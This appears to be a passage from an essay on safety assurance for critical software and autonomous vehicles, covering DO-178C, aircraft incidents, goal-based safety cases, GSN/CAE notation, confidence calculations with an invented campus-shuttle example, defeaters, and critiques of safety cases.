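The largest jump is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. Many of them concern low-level requirements, which sit between the high-level requirements and the code and which Level D doesn't require. Level A adds only two objectives to those of Level B, MC/DC coverage and a check on compiled code that developers can't trace back to the source code.

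Those two objectives, together with 12 more independent checks, correspond to a hundredfold reduction in the allowed probability of failure. Nobody has derived one from the other. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, calls the relationship a conundrum, because the objectives are about whether the software is correct and the target is about how often it fails. The tests in DO-178C are local checks of correctness, so they don't sample normal operation in a way that would give a failure rate. Rushby also says that without a documented argument, the purpose of some of the evidence, such as MC/DC, is unclear.

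He has an answer to the conundrum, though. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the software contains any critical fault, and that faulty software fails with probability *f* in each hour. The chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is then

(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *f*)^*n*

The second term shrinks as the hours add up, but the total never falls below 1 − *p*. Software that certainly has a fault, and fails on average once in ten million hours, has practically no chance (about e^−100) of surviving a billion hours across a large fleet. If reviewers are justified in being 99% confident that the software has no critical fault, its chance of surviving is at least 99%, however long the fleet flies. On this view, meeting more objectives gives people more reason to believe that the software has no critical fault, but doesn't directly reduce a failure rate.

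This makes the levels look much more sensible, but it doesn't justify the particular numbers. The probability *p* is a degree of belief, and nobody has shown how much meeting each objective should change it. A critical fault can also be in the requirements, which DO-178C largely takes as given.

### False alarms, exceptions and missing reasons

Designers of critical systems often add a monitor that shuts down a channel when something looks wrong. The monitor can fail to act when it should or act when it shouldn't. In 1997 the flight displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 restarted while the crew were recovering from a spin. Rushby classifies the restart as the second kind of failure.

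Koopman prefers false alarms to obliviousness. That is easy to accept for a nuclear reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown mainly costs money. But it is harder to accept for aircraft and robotaxis, because pilots recovering from a spin need their displays, and a robotaxi that stops for no reason may be in front of a fire engine. Complaints about false alarms can therefore reveal a real hazard, even if Uber's one-second delay was a bad way to deal with them.

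At step 6, developers ask for permission to break a rule. DO-178B, the 1992 version, allowed alternative methods if the developer explained how the system would still meet its safety objectives. For example, a team that wants to replace some tests with a mathematical proof has to show that the proof achieves what the tests were meant to achieve, which is difficult if the standard doesn't explain the tests' purpose. DO-178C added that the developer could present this explanation as an assurance case. Security checklists have a similar provision for "compensating controls", which lets an organisation that can't apply a listed control argue that another gives comparable protection.

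Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tried to recover the missing reasons by rewriting DO-178C as an assurance case in *Explicate ’78*. They kept as close as possible to the standard and its official commentary and avoided inventing reasons of their own.

At Level D, the main claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two supporting claims are that the high-level software requirements properly carry out the system requirements given to the software, and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. Both concern correctness, so to reach a conclusion about safety, Holloway and Graydon had to assume that a separate safety process had already put everything necessary into the system requirements. Developers must also tell the people running that process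 about any requirements they add. A second argument justifies confidence in the first based on how the developers work, including their planning, version control and quality assurance.

At Level D, a developer has to show that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent, compliant with the system requirements and traceable to them. At Level C, the high-level requirements must also be verifiable, conform to the project's standards and contain accurate algorithms. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why the shorter list suffices at Level D, so they could only assert that it does. The committee behind DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which levels should have them.

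When Rushby tried to reconstruct a small part of the argument, he found an ambiguity. The title of one objective suggests that every high-level requirement must come from a system requirement, which would keep out functions that nobody asked for. The objective's text describes the opposite direction, from system requirements to high-level ones. A developer who followed only the text could meet every system requirement and still add unwanted functions.

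Level B adds a check that the high-level requirements suit the computer that will run the software. Rushby's work on a Space Shuttle function for choosing which thrusters to fire shows why this check is useful. The function's requirements came from simulation code and specified three nested loops. The team spent many months on the requirements before discovering that the Shuttle's old computers couldn't execute the loops in the few milliseconds available.

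When a standard doesn't give reasons for its rules, developers can't tell which ones still matter after the technology changes. In *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, Johansson and Koopman (2022) want a stronger link between the practices that car standards require and the safety that results. They leave open whether developers could drop some practices or need to add others.

### The safety record of aircraft software

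The best argument for DO-178C is the safety record of aircraft whose software follows it. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airplane incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. He repeated the claim after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

A more recent event is harder to classify. In late 2025 Airbus had operators of thousands of A320-family jets change the software or hardware of a flight-control computer after one aircraft pitched down without a command. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. The corruption starts in the hardware, but for most of the aircraft the remedy was an earlier version of the software. Anyone repeating Rushby's claim would be wise to qualify it by mentioning this event.

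In 2013 Rushby thought that the record could support a claim of a software failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, perhaps even 10⁻⁸, which is impressive but short of the 10⁻⁹ target. Graydon and Holloway doubt that it shows the standard works. The developers' care may explain both the safety of their software and their compliance with the standard. Nobody has measured the correlation properly, and assessors seem to differ in how strictly they apply the rules. A standard that suited older aircraft might work less well for more complex or autonomous systems.

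At a workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014, participants couldn't agree on what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers the power to reject bad systems. Several participants thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Even if they are right, standards might still be useful for keeping weaker teams out.

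Rushby's distinction between software and requirements also affects how the record should be interpreted. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London because some of its fuel tanks were critically low. The two fuel computers compared their health, and the one judged healthier took control of the data bus, but a fault prevented it from sending anything. The backups stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Rushby presents this as an example of correct but imperfect software.

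The 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. By Rushby's account, the trouble began with the engines, which sat far in front of the wing. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing), the engine casings generated lift that pushed the nose up. This reduced the force a pilot needed on the control column to keep pulling the nose up, which a certification rule forbids. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a function that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser.

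Boeing designed MCAS to act only when the angle of attack and the g-force were both beyond their limits. It later extended the function to milder manoeuvres and removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS in routine flight. This appears to have happened soon after take-off in both crashes. Boeing had not disclosed the details of MCAS to the pilots, and they were unable to correct it.

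As far as Rushby could tell, the software did what its requirements specified. He blames the failure on the design of the whole system, which falls under a separate guideline, ARP 4754A. That defence of DO-178C is fair, but it makes compliance with the standard much weaker evidence of safety, because software that correctly carries out a dangerous instruction still endangers passengers. Holloway and Graydon identify the same limit, since a developer who follows DO-178C may simply implement bad requirements well.

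Boeing added MCAS to comply with a prescriptive rule about column force. The rule was based on a sensible lesson from older aircraft, but it didn't cover the hazard that a new way of complying would create. Boeing also overestimated pilots' ability to respond. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it. In ISO 26262, an optimistic controllability rating would have much the same effect.

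Koopman's "useful fiction" describes this history quite well. A software standard can assume that somebody else has worked out the requirements and the environment. Usually somebody has done so well enough, but when nobody has, following the standard more strictly doesn't help.

### From rules to goals

British regulators had already begun to put that responsibility on the companies that create the risk. After the Windscale fire of 1957, the nuclear industry used safety cases to explain its plant designs, and legislation required these cases from 1965. Engineers wrote the early ones in ordinary prose, describing the design and the reasons for it.

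In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended a similar approach to health and safety in general. It held that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals without prescribing methods. Safety measures also had to be "reasonably practicable", so companies could weigh cost against risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 followed this approach. After the Flixborough explosion that year, regulators drafted what was in essence a safety case requirement for hazardous plants. Before it could take effect, there was a large release of dioxin at Seveso, in Italy. The European Community then issued a directive, based on the British work, that required a safety report from such plants.

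The offshore oil and gas industry still operated under an older permit system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed the Robens approach and recommended goal-based safety cases. The industry adopted them, and reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases as a response to industries where assurance had meant following design rules. Critics thought these rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work better, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The offshore figures have the same weakness as the aircraft record, because companies had strong reasons to improve after Piper Alpha under any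 form of regulation.

A drawback of the new approach is that perhaps only the developers and one regulator will ever read a particular safety case, whereas a whole industry examines a published standard. Rushby calls this his largest concern, because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. He recommends that industries write and scrutinise shared templates, which each company then adapts to its own system. The company would still have to find any hazards that the template doesn't cover.

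## Deductive safety cases

Even with a good template, a company has to explain why its own system is safe. At step 7 of Koopman's path, developers do this with a full safety case but still pretend that their knowledge is complete. A small example shows where the argument assumes complete knowledge and how much depends on that assumption.

### A case for a campus shuttle

Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle around its campus at up to 15 miles an hour. (The example and its numbers are made up.) Its engineers could build the safety case with a six-step method devised by Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose doctoral thesis did much to develop the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Richard Hawkins, also at York, still uses Kelly's method for the core of a safety case in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*.

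The engineers first state the top claim: "The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the campus loop." They then define its terms. "The shuttle" is a particular vehicle running a particular version of the software, and "the campus loop" is a marked route in daylight. "Acceptably safe" means that the risk from every one of the shuttle's hazards is below an agreed level. (A real case would also have to limit the total risk.)

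Next they choose a strategy and write down what it relies on. Here the strategy is to go through the hazards one at a time, so it relies on a list of hazards. Carrying out the strategy gives them a smaller claim about each hazard. They repeat these five steps until every remaining claim is simple enough to support directly with evidence, and in the sixth step they cite that evidence.

| Hazard | Mitigation | Evidence |
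|---|---|---|
| The shuttle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | It detects people on or near the road and brakes | Track tests with moving dummies |
| The brakes fail | A second, independent braking circuit | Fault analysis and bench tests |
| Hard braking throws a passenger to the floor | Seats with belts for everyone | Braking tests with a full load |
| The shuttle pulls away with someone in the doorway | A lock that cuts power to the motor while a door is open | Inspection and repeated door tests |

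The four smaller claims are less separate than the table suggests. If the shuttle brakes harder for pedestrians, the first risk falls but the third rises, so the engineers have to support all four claims for the same version of the design. Rushby gives a starker example of why claims are hard to split up: you can't show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

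Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram, in either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the London company Adelard. The two notations have mostly the same parts under different names.

| Part of the shuttle case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| "The shuttle is acceptably safe" | Goal | Claim |
| Going through the hazards one at a time | Strategy | Argument |
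| The track test results | Solution | Evidence |
| "The list of hazards is complete" | Assumption | Side condition |

CAE and GSN differ mainly in how much the writer has to explain. CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step. In GSN, writers may leave out the strategy and its justification if they think the step is obvious. Rushby dislikes this because two readers may fill the gap differently.

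CAE also provides five standard kinds of argument step, called blocks. The shuttle case needs three of them. "Concretion" turns "acceptably safe" into a precise criterion, "decomposition" splits the claim by hazard, and "evidence incorporation" connects the test records to the smaller claims. The other two are "calculation" and "substitution", such as arguing from a model to the real system.

The last row of the table usually contains the false assumption of complete knowledge. The GSN community's standard includes an example about a control system with three hazards. The top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate, but one of the goals below it covers only the *identified* hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that the first hazard has been eliminated, and fault tree analysis supports limits on the probability of the other two. The assumption "All hazards have been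 identified" appears in an ellipse to the side, with no evidence to support it.

### Where unknown hazards enter

Written out as a list, the shuttle argument has five premises:

1. The risk of hitting pedestrians and cyclists is below the agreed level.
2. The risk from brake failure is below the agreed level.
3. The risk of throwing passengers to the floor is below the agreed level.
4. The risk of pulling away with someone in the doorway is below the agreed level.
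5. The shuttle has no other hazards.

Given the definition of "acceptably safe", the top claim must be true if all five premises are true. Without the fifth premise, it can be false even if the other four are true.

Suppose students tie a slackline, a strap for balancing on, across the road between a tree and a lamp post. The shuttle's sensors miss the thin strap, the shuttle drives into it, and the strap tears loose and injures someone sitting on the grass. Nobody is in the shuttle's path, the brakes work, the passengers stay in their seats and the doors are shut. If students do this often enough, the first four premises are all true but the shuttle is not acceptably safe.

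The fifth premise repairs the logic by ruling out the slackline in advance. The engineers learn nothing about the campus by writing it down, but they now have a claim to support. They can describe who took part in the hazard analysis, what method they used and how long they watched the road, although none of this proves that they thought of everything.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose that the engineers are 95% confident in each of the first four premises and 80% confident in the fifth. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than the sum of the separate chances:

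0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.4

The chance would be exactly 0.4 if no two premises could be false together, and any overlap makes it smaller. The engineers can therefore be at least 60% confident that all five are true. If the premises are independent of one another, they can multiply instead:

0.95⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

Doubt about completeness lowers both results the most. If much more testing raised the first four figures to 99%, the guaranteed confidence would rise only from 0.6 to 0.76. Even perfect mitigation of every listed hazard would raise it only to 0.8. These figures measure how well the case supports its claim, so they are lower bounds on the probability that the shuttle is safe. The shuttle might be safe even if the list is incomplete, for example because the missing hazard is trivial.

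Both methods give low confidence in large cases. Rushby calculates that ten claims, each with 99% confidence, give about 0.9 by either method. With a hundred such claims, multiplying gives 0.37 and adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to a fragment of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, and each needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. To reach the same figure, the shuttle engineers would need about 99% confidence in each of their five premises, including the premise that their list of hazards was complete.

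An overall figure can also rise because of evidence unrelated to the weakest premise. Rushby borrows an example from the philosopher Brandon Fitelson, in which somebody draws a card and tells you it's an ace. This raises the probability that it's the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, yet the probability that the card is red is still 1/2. Similarly, good brake tests make it more likely that all five premises are true, but they provide no information about slacklines.

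Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in these arguments, most of them more elaborate than adding or multiplying. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway changed details in the proposals' original examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby defend multiplication for the special case in which every reasoning step is deductive and the claims are independent. That seems reasonable, but someone still has to estimate the confidence values to be multiplied.

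### Why the experts call these cases inductive

Hawkins writes that safety cases are mostly inductive, because the people writing them can't prove the claims with certainty. Rushby agrees that a case as a whole is necessarily inductive. In their sense of the word, almost no safety case is deductive. Koopman uses "deductive" differently, to describe what the people writing a case assume about their own knowledge.

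Others besides Koopman use "deductive" loosely. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe traditional engineering cases as typically deductive and as relying on an analysis of all hazards, which is close to Koopman's meaning. Courtois (2005), in *Towards a Deductive Approach for the Safety Justification of Computer Based Systems*, wants the demonstration of a nuclear computer system's safety to be as deductive as possible, but also lists "inductive" among the properties it should have, apparently because the people constructing it reason backwards from the claim to the evidence.

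Everyone here accepts that a case can miss a hazard. What they disagree about is where the author should put that doubt. Rushby argues that it should never be in a reasoning step, which derives a claim from smaller claims. Take a step whose premises only suggest the conclusion:

*p*₁ and *p*₂ and … and *p*ₙ suggest *c*

If the step is any good, there must be some missing premise *a* that would make it deductive:

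*a* and *p*₁ and *p*₂ and … and *p*ₙ entail *c*

In the shuttle case, *a* is the premise that there are no other hazards. If the people writing the safety case know what *a* is, they should write it down and support it. Otherwise, they can't tell how much doubt it represents, so calling the step inductive gives nobody a way to judge it. Rushby would therefore make every reasoning step deductive and leave all the uncertainty in the steps from evidence to the lowest claims.

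The reviewer can then check each reasoning step by determining whether the smaller claims entail the larger one. With an inductive step, it's unclear when the reviewer should be satisfied, and authors tend to add more supporting material just in case.

One objection to calling any step of a safety case deductive comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but only if nobody has encased it in something rigid, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on indefinitely. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that such open-ended provisos raise a problem for scientific theories. If they do, it seems more honest to call every step inductive.

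Rushby admits that claiming to know all the provisos that matter is hubris, but he still prefers making that claim because it gives reviewers something definite to challenge. This works only if reviewers do challenge it. In the GSN standard's example, a busy reviewer could easily read the assumption in the ellipse and move on without questioning whether it is true.

### Toulmin's model

The people who developed safety cases knew that they couldn't be certain of everything that affects safety, so they drew on the work of Stephen Toulmin. In the 1950s he argued that formal logic neglects the less-than-certain reasoning that people use in practice. His model has six parts, which for the first hazard of the shuttle might look like this:

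- *Claim:* The shuttle stops for pedestrians.
- *Data:* It stopped for the dummy in every track test.
- *Warrant:* A shuttle that stops for these dummies will stop for people.
- *Backing:* In measurements, the sensors responded to dummies and people alike.
- *Qualifier:* Almost certainly.
- *Rebuttal:* Unless the person is carrying something that hides their outline.

Rushby regards Toulmin's influence on safety cases as unfortunate. In ordinary logic, a reviewer can check the form of an argument without knowing anything about its subject, and check separately whether the premises are true. Toulmin gave up this separation because he was interested in subjects such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby thinks that doubts about a machine are doubts about facts and don't require a different kind of logic. He adds that safety case authors seem to have dropped Toulmin's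 qualifier, which indicates how certain each step is meant to be.

In an experiment by Adelman and colleagues, people used Toulmin's method to judge the arguments in two invented magazine articles, and the results were inconclusive. Even Rushby thinks the task was too different from reviewing a safety case to prove much.

Hawkins thinks that Toulmin's foundations are sound and that the existing notations contain everything an author needs. He attributes poor safety cases to a poor process. The rebuttal is the natural place in Toulmin's model for an unlisted hazard, but an author can only write down exceptions that somebody has thought of, so the rebuttal handles such hazards no better than Rushby's fifth premise does.

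### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby built Rushby's preference for deductive reasoning steps into Assurance 2.0, which also requires the steps from evidence to claims to pass a threshold. They call this an instance of "natural language deductivism", which treats an argument in ordinary language as an approximation to a valid proof. Its premises and conclusion are plausible rather than certain.

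To pass the threshold, evidence has to help a reader distinguish between the claim and its negation. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Strong evidence for the claim scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0.

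Suppose a shuttle that reliably stops for pedestrians has a 95% chance of passing the track tests. If the tests use a single dummy in an empty car park at noon, an unreliable shuttle might have an 80% chance of passing too, and the score for a pass is only 0.09. If the dummies step out from behind parked vans at dusk, the unreliable shuttle's chance might drop to 10%, and the score for a pass rises to 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities, because asking whether an unreliable shuttle could have passed is useful even without them.

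The premise that the list of hazards is complete is hard to support. A hazard analysis that missed something usually produces a list that looks just as complete as one that didn't, so the list is weak evidence of its own completeness. It would be stronger evidence if a second team did its own analysis without seeing the first list and found nothing new, though both teams could still miss an unusual hazard, such as a slackline.

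Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim, "something missing here", to any step of an unfinished case that isn't yet deductive. The finished case has to be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have searched thoroughly for reasons to doubt it, and have resolved or consciously accepted each one they found. Bloomfield and Rushby also write that a case loses this status when there may be doubts that its authors don't know about. Taken literally, that would rule out an indefeasible case for any shuttle on a road where people can create unforeseen hazards, for example by tying things to lamp posts. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the criterion as requiring that no *credible* doubts remain that would change the conclusion. Engineers could meet that version, but they would have to decide whether the possibility of an unidentified hazard counts as a credible doubt.

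The later paper *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) says that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, and that reviewers should instead consider the positive argument, the reasons to doubt it and the doubts that remain. This is more sensible than relying on a figure like 0.65, but the result is harder to compare with a threshold.

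### Removing defeaters one at a time

In eliminative argumentation, authors gain confidence by listing reasons to doubt a claim and then removing them. Goodenough and colleagues developed the method from an idea in Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620, that a theory becomes more tenable as people eliminate their reasons for doubting it. These reasons are called defeaters, and the method distinguishes three kinds:

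- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Another shuttle of the same model hit a cyclist last month.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. The dummies all wore high-visibility jackets.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself. Some of the test logs are missing.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a "Baconian probability". If the engineers have thought of ten defeaters and resolved eight, they write 8|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much more confident you should be after resolving one more defeater. Rushby adds that the figure isn't a probability in the mathematical sense and that authors can easily inflate it. The shuttle engineers could add thirty trivial defeaters, resolve them all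 and report 38|40, with the same two serious ones still unresolved.

Rushby also objects that nobody can tell when a list of defeaters is complete. Engineers have the same problem with lists of hazards, so switching to defeaters doesn't solve it. He still considers defeaters an excellent way to test a case, as long as the case has a detailed positive argument for them to challenge. In many situations, the method in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is to address defeaters until reviewers judge that they no longer raise significant doubt.

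Finding defeaters takes a lot of work and imagination, so researchers have tried to automate it. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two cases and asked it for defeaters. One case was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other for a drone's battery. For the claim that the drone has enough charge to complete its mission, a typical defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

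Human analysts had listed 123 defeaters for the two cases. For each case, the model fully matched more than half and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. It also suggested five reasonable new defeaters for the drone, including external interference that the drone must keep avoiding, such as bird attacks.

GPT-3.5 struggled to identify defeaters that challenged unstated assumptions, such as the assumption that the collider's protection system was monitoring the right signal. Another assumption that often goes unstated in safety cases is that every hazard has been listed. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

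### Completeness relative to a model

Courtois offers a way to prove the completeness premise. He observes that completeness is a property of a model, so an engineer can demonstrate it only by comparison with an existing model. If the shuttle engineers modelled the campus as four kinds of road user, three kinds of weather and a dozen manoeuvres, they could prove that their analysis covers every combination. They would still have to establish whether the model fits the campus, which Courtois thinks can be easier to examine precisely. In this example, the model misses the slackline because it has no category for straps.

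Deductive safety cases work best in closed environments. When engineers replaced an instrumentation system at the Belgian nuclear plant Tihange 1 in 2004, the agreed requirements included that the digital system's inputs and outputs should follow the logic of the old one, that it should be at least as reliable, and that no single failure should disable a protection function. The old system gave the engineers a concrete reference for what the new one had to do. Engineers building a driverless shuttle have no comparable reference, because no one has written a full specification of what a bus driver does.

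Courtois also wants authors to report everything that casts doubt on the completeness of their claims, including any event they considered and left out. This lets an independent reviewer see what the authors decided to ignore.

The gap between the model and the world is more dangerous when someone may attack the system. Suppose that the shuttle accepts stop commands by radio, and the engineers prove that nobody can forge one without the secret key. If the model assumes that the key stays secret, even a flawless proof doesn't apply to an attacker who copies the key from a technician's laptop. Students with a slackline aren't trying to violate the engineers' assumptions, but an attacker may look for one that fails. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the attacker needs only one vulnerability, while the defender has to protect against all of them.

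### Mixing kinds of reasoning for AI systems

Lee and colleagues think AI systems make almost every part of a traditional safety case harder to support. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Some tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may change a model without the knowledge of the company whose product depends on it.

They therefore propose combining several kinds of reasoning and making explicit which one each part of a case uses. Apart from deduction and induction, they include these three:

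- *Abductive* reasoning infers the best explanation of what testers have observed.
- *Statistical* reasoning draws conclusions about a population from a sample.
- *Analogical* reasoning carries a conclusion over from a similar system.

An evaluator who can't establish the right answer may argue that an AI system is no worse than the human process it replaces. One case study is about a system for evaluating government tenders, where this comparison is a natural starting point.

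Rushby's complaint about inductive steps applies more strongly here, since a reviewer must keep several standards of good reasoning apart and has no agreed way to combine them. But naming the kind of reasoning meets a request Rushby made in 2015. He wanted any case that wasn't fully deductive to indicate, for each step, whether the premises imply the conclusion or only suggest it.

Adding a premise such as "the model has no dangerous abilities that our tests failed to reveal" can make an inductive step in an AI model's safety case deductive. The premise states the assumption explicitly, so critics can challenge it directly. But the evidence is no better than before, because the premise needs the same tests, comparisons and expert judgement to support it as the inductive step did.

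### The Nimrod Review and Leveson's critique

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, exploded in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing everyone on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He concluded that the RAF would not have lost the aircraft if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care.

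Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them more proportionate. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind authors that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Rushby describes the failure in the Nimrod case as essentially one of not disclosing known hazards. He sets such malpractice aside by assuming that the organisation writing a case is disciplined enough to prevent it. This simplifies his discussion of logic but leaves out a common-sense worry about safety cases, that the people writing them may just want to get them finished.

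Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases in several papers. As Hawkins summarises them, she identifies three problems:

- *Confirmation bias.* Authors who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't.
- *Assurance after the fact.* If engineers write the case once the design is finished, it can't influence the design, and there is pressure to reach the desired conclusion.
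- *Paperwork.* The authors aim to produce the required document, which nobody then uses.

Hawkins accepts that these problems are common and changes the process to address them. The people writing the case pause after each layer of the argument to look for challenges to it, and deal with them before adding the next layer. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times during development. Hawkins also separates two arguments, one that the engineers have reduced the risks and another that their tests and methods deserve trust. Writers often mix the two, which pads the case and makes it hard for a reader to notice that it has left out a danger.

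Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to record the defeaters they have considered, so that later reviewers can see which doubts they examined and which they missed. They also suggest that a second team write a "countercase", which argues that the system is not safe. This is probably the most direct answer to Leveson, because it makes looking for problems somebody's job. A countercase also needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

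Both remedies rely on people noticing errors, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Greenwell and colleagues examined three published safety cases and found fallacious reasoning in all three. Rushby thinks that strictly deductive steps would make such fallacies rarer and easier to catch. But he also noticed that different reviewers in the study had found different errors, so a single independent review might miss a lot.

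A computer can check deductive steps more reliably than a person can. In Rushby's examples, it will reject the argument that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is dead. It will accept the argument that all men are mortal and Spiderman is a man, so Spiderman is mortal, because objecting to the second premise requires knowing about Spiderman. The main problem with the Nimrod safety case was what it left out, and a logic checker cannot detect a hazard that nobody has entered.

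Patrick Graydon found that readers may disagree about what a diagram means, even before they consider its logic. GSN has a "context" node, in which an author might refer to the definition of the system. Graydon identified three interpretations of the node and warned that a mismatch between readers could have serious consequences. Suppose the shuttle case has a node referring to version 3 of the software. The operator may take it as background information, while the regulator takes it as a claim that version 3 is running. After an update to version 4, each could believe that checking the difference was the other's job. An explicit side condition, "the shuttle on the road runs version 3", would make the disagreement visible.

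### Evidence that safety cases improve outcomes

Buhl and colleagues found little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and the offshore record is ambiguous. The studies by Greenwell and by Gohar and Lutz examine the quality of arguments, and nobody knows how strongly that quality affects how many people get hurt. Haddon-Cave's judgement that a competent case would have saved XV230 is informed, but it is a counterfactual about a single aircraft.

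Bloomfield and Rushby believe that existing safety cases have served traditional systems well, but they have seen such cases work poorly with machine learning. They also report some success in training engineers and managers with the ideas behind Assurance 2.0. These impressions come from the method's inventors, so they don't show that it works better than the alternatives.

Rushby proposed in 2015 to test his preference for deductive steps by reworking some existing cases. A more informative experiment might be to plant errors in several versions of the same case and count how many the reviewers find in each. The experimenters wouldn't need to wait for accidents, and they could compare GSN with CAE, or cases that record defeaters with cases that don't. However, they could only leave out hazards they already knew about.

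## Open environments and hazards nobody listed

At step 8 of Koopman's path, developers move their system into more open environments and admit that they never fully understood the requirements or the surroundings. Some autonomous systems never had to take this step. The Docklands Light Railway in London, for example, runs trains without drivers. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Such railways have good safety records, and their engineers can list nearly all the hazards because the operator largely controls what gets near a train, whereas a robotaxi company has no such control over a city street.

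The task is also harder to define on a street. If you ask someone to drive you from York to London, you don't explain what to do about a fallen branch, or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Drivers fill in such details from general knowledge. A driverless car's engineers have to specify them or leave them to the software. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. The gap widens as the environment gets more complex and as people hand more decisions to a machine that doesn't understand the context as they do.

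The premise that there are no other hazards was hard to support for a campus shuttle. For a city it is almost certainly false.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a robotaxi company knows from years of counting that somebody steps out between parked cars once every 2,000 miles on average. It can't predict when this will next happen, but it can design for the known rate. This unpredictability is chance variation, which more counting won't remove. If the company has counted for only ten days in a new city, it is also unsure of the rate itself. That is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the company collects more data.

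A hazard that nobody has thought of is also a matter of epistemic uncertainty, but the company can't reduce it in the same way because it doesn't know what to count. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished decisions where people know the possible futures and their probabilities from decisions where they know only the possible futures. With an unlisted hazard, the company doesn't even know the possible futures. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites the economist Sheila Dow's view that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known with certainty. If she is right, "80% confidence that the list of hazards is complete" must be a judgement rather than a measured frequency.

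A machine-learning model can have a low average error rate and still fail on hazards its developers did not anticipate. Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible over a set of examples, but Varshney (2016) argues in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that this objective is not always sufficient when safety is at stake. Suppose one person in 10,000 in the training pictures wears bright yellow. Missing all of them would raise the model's error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Koopman's team found this problem in practice in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing and had apparently not been trained on rain or construction sites.

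### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a car that fails to detect people wearing yellow may have no fault. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It replaced a 2019 specification and applies to every level of driving automation.

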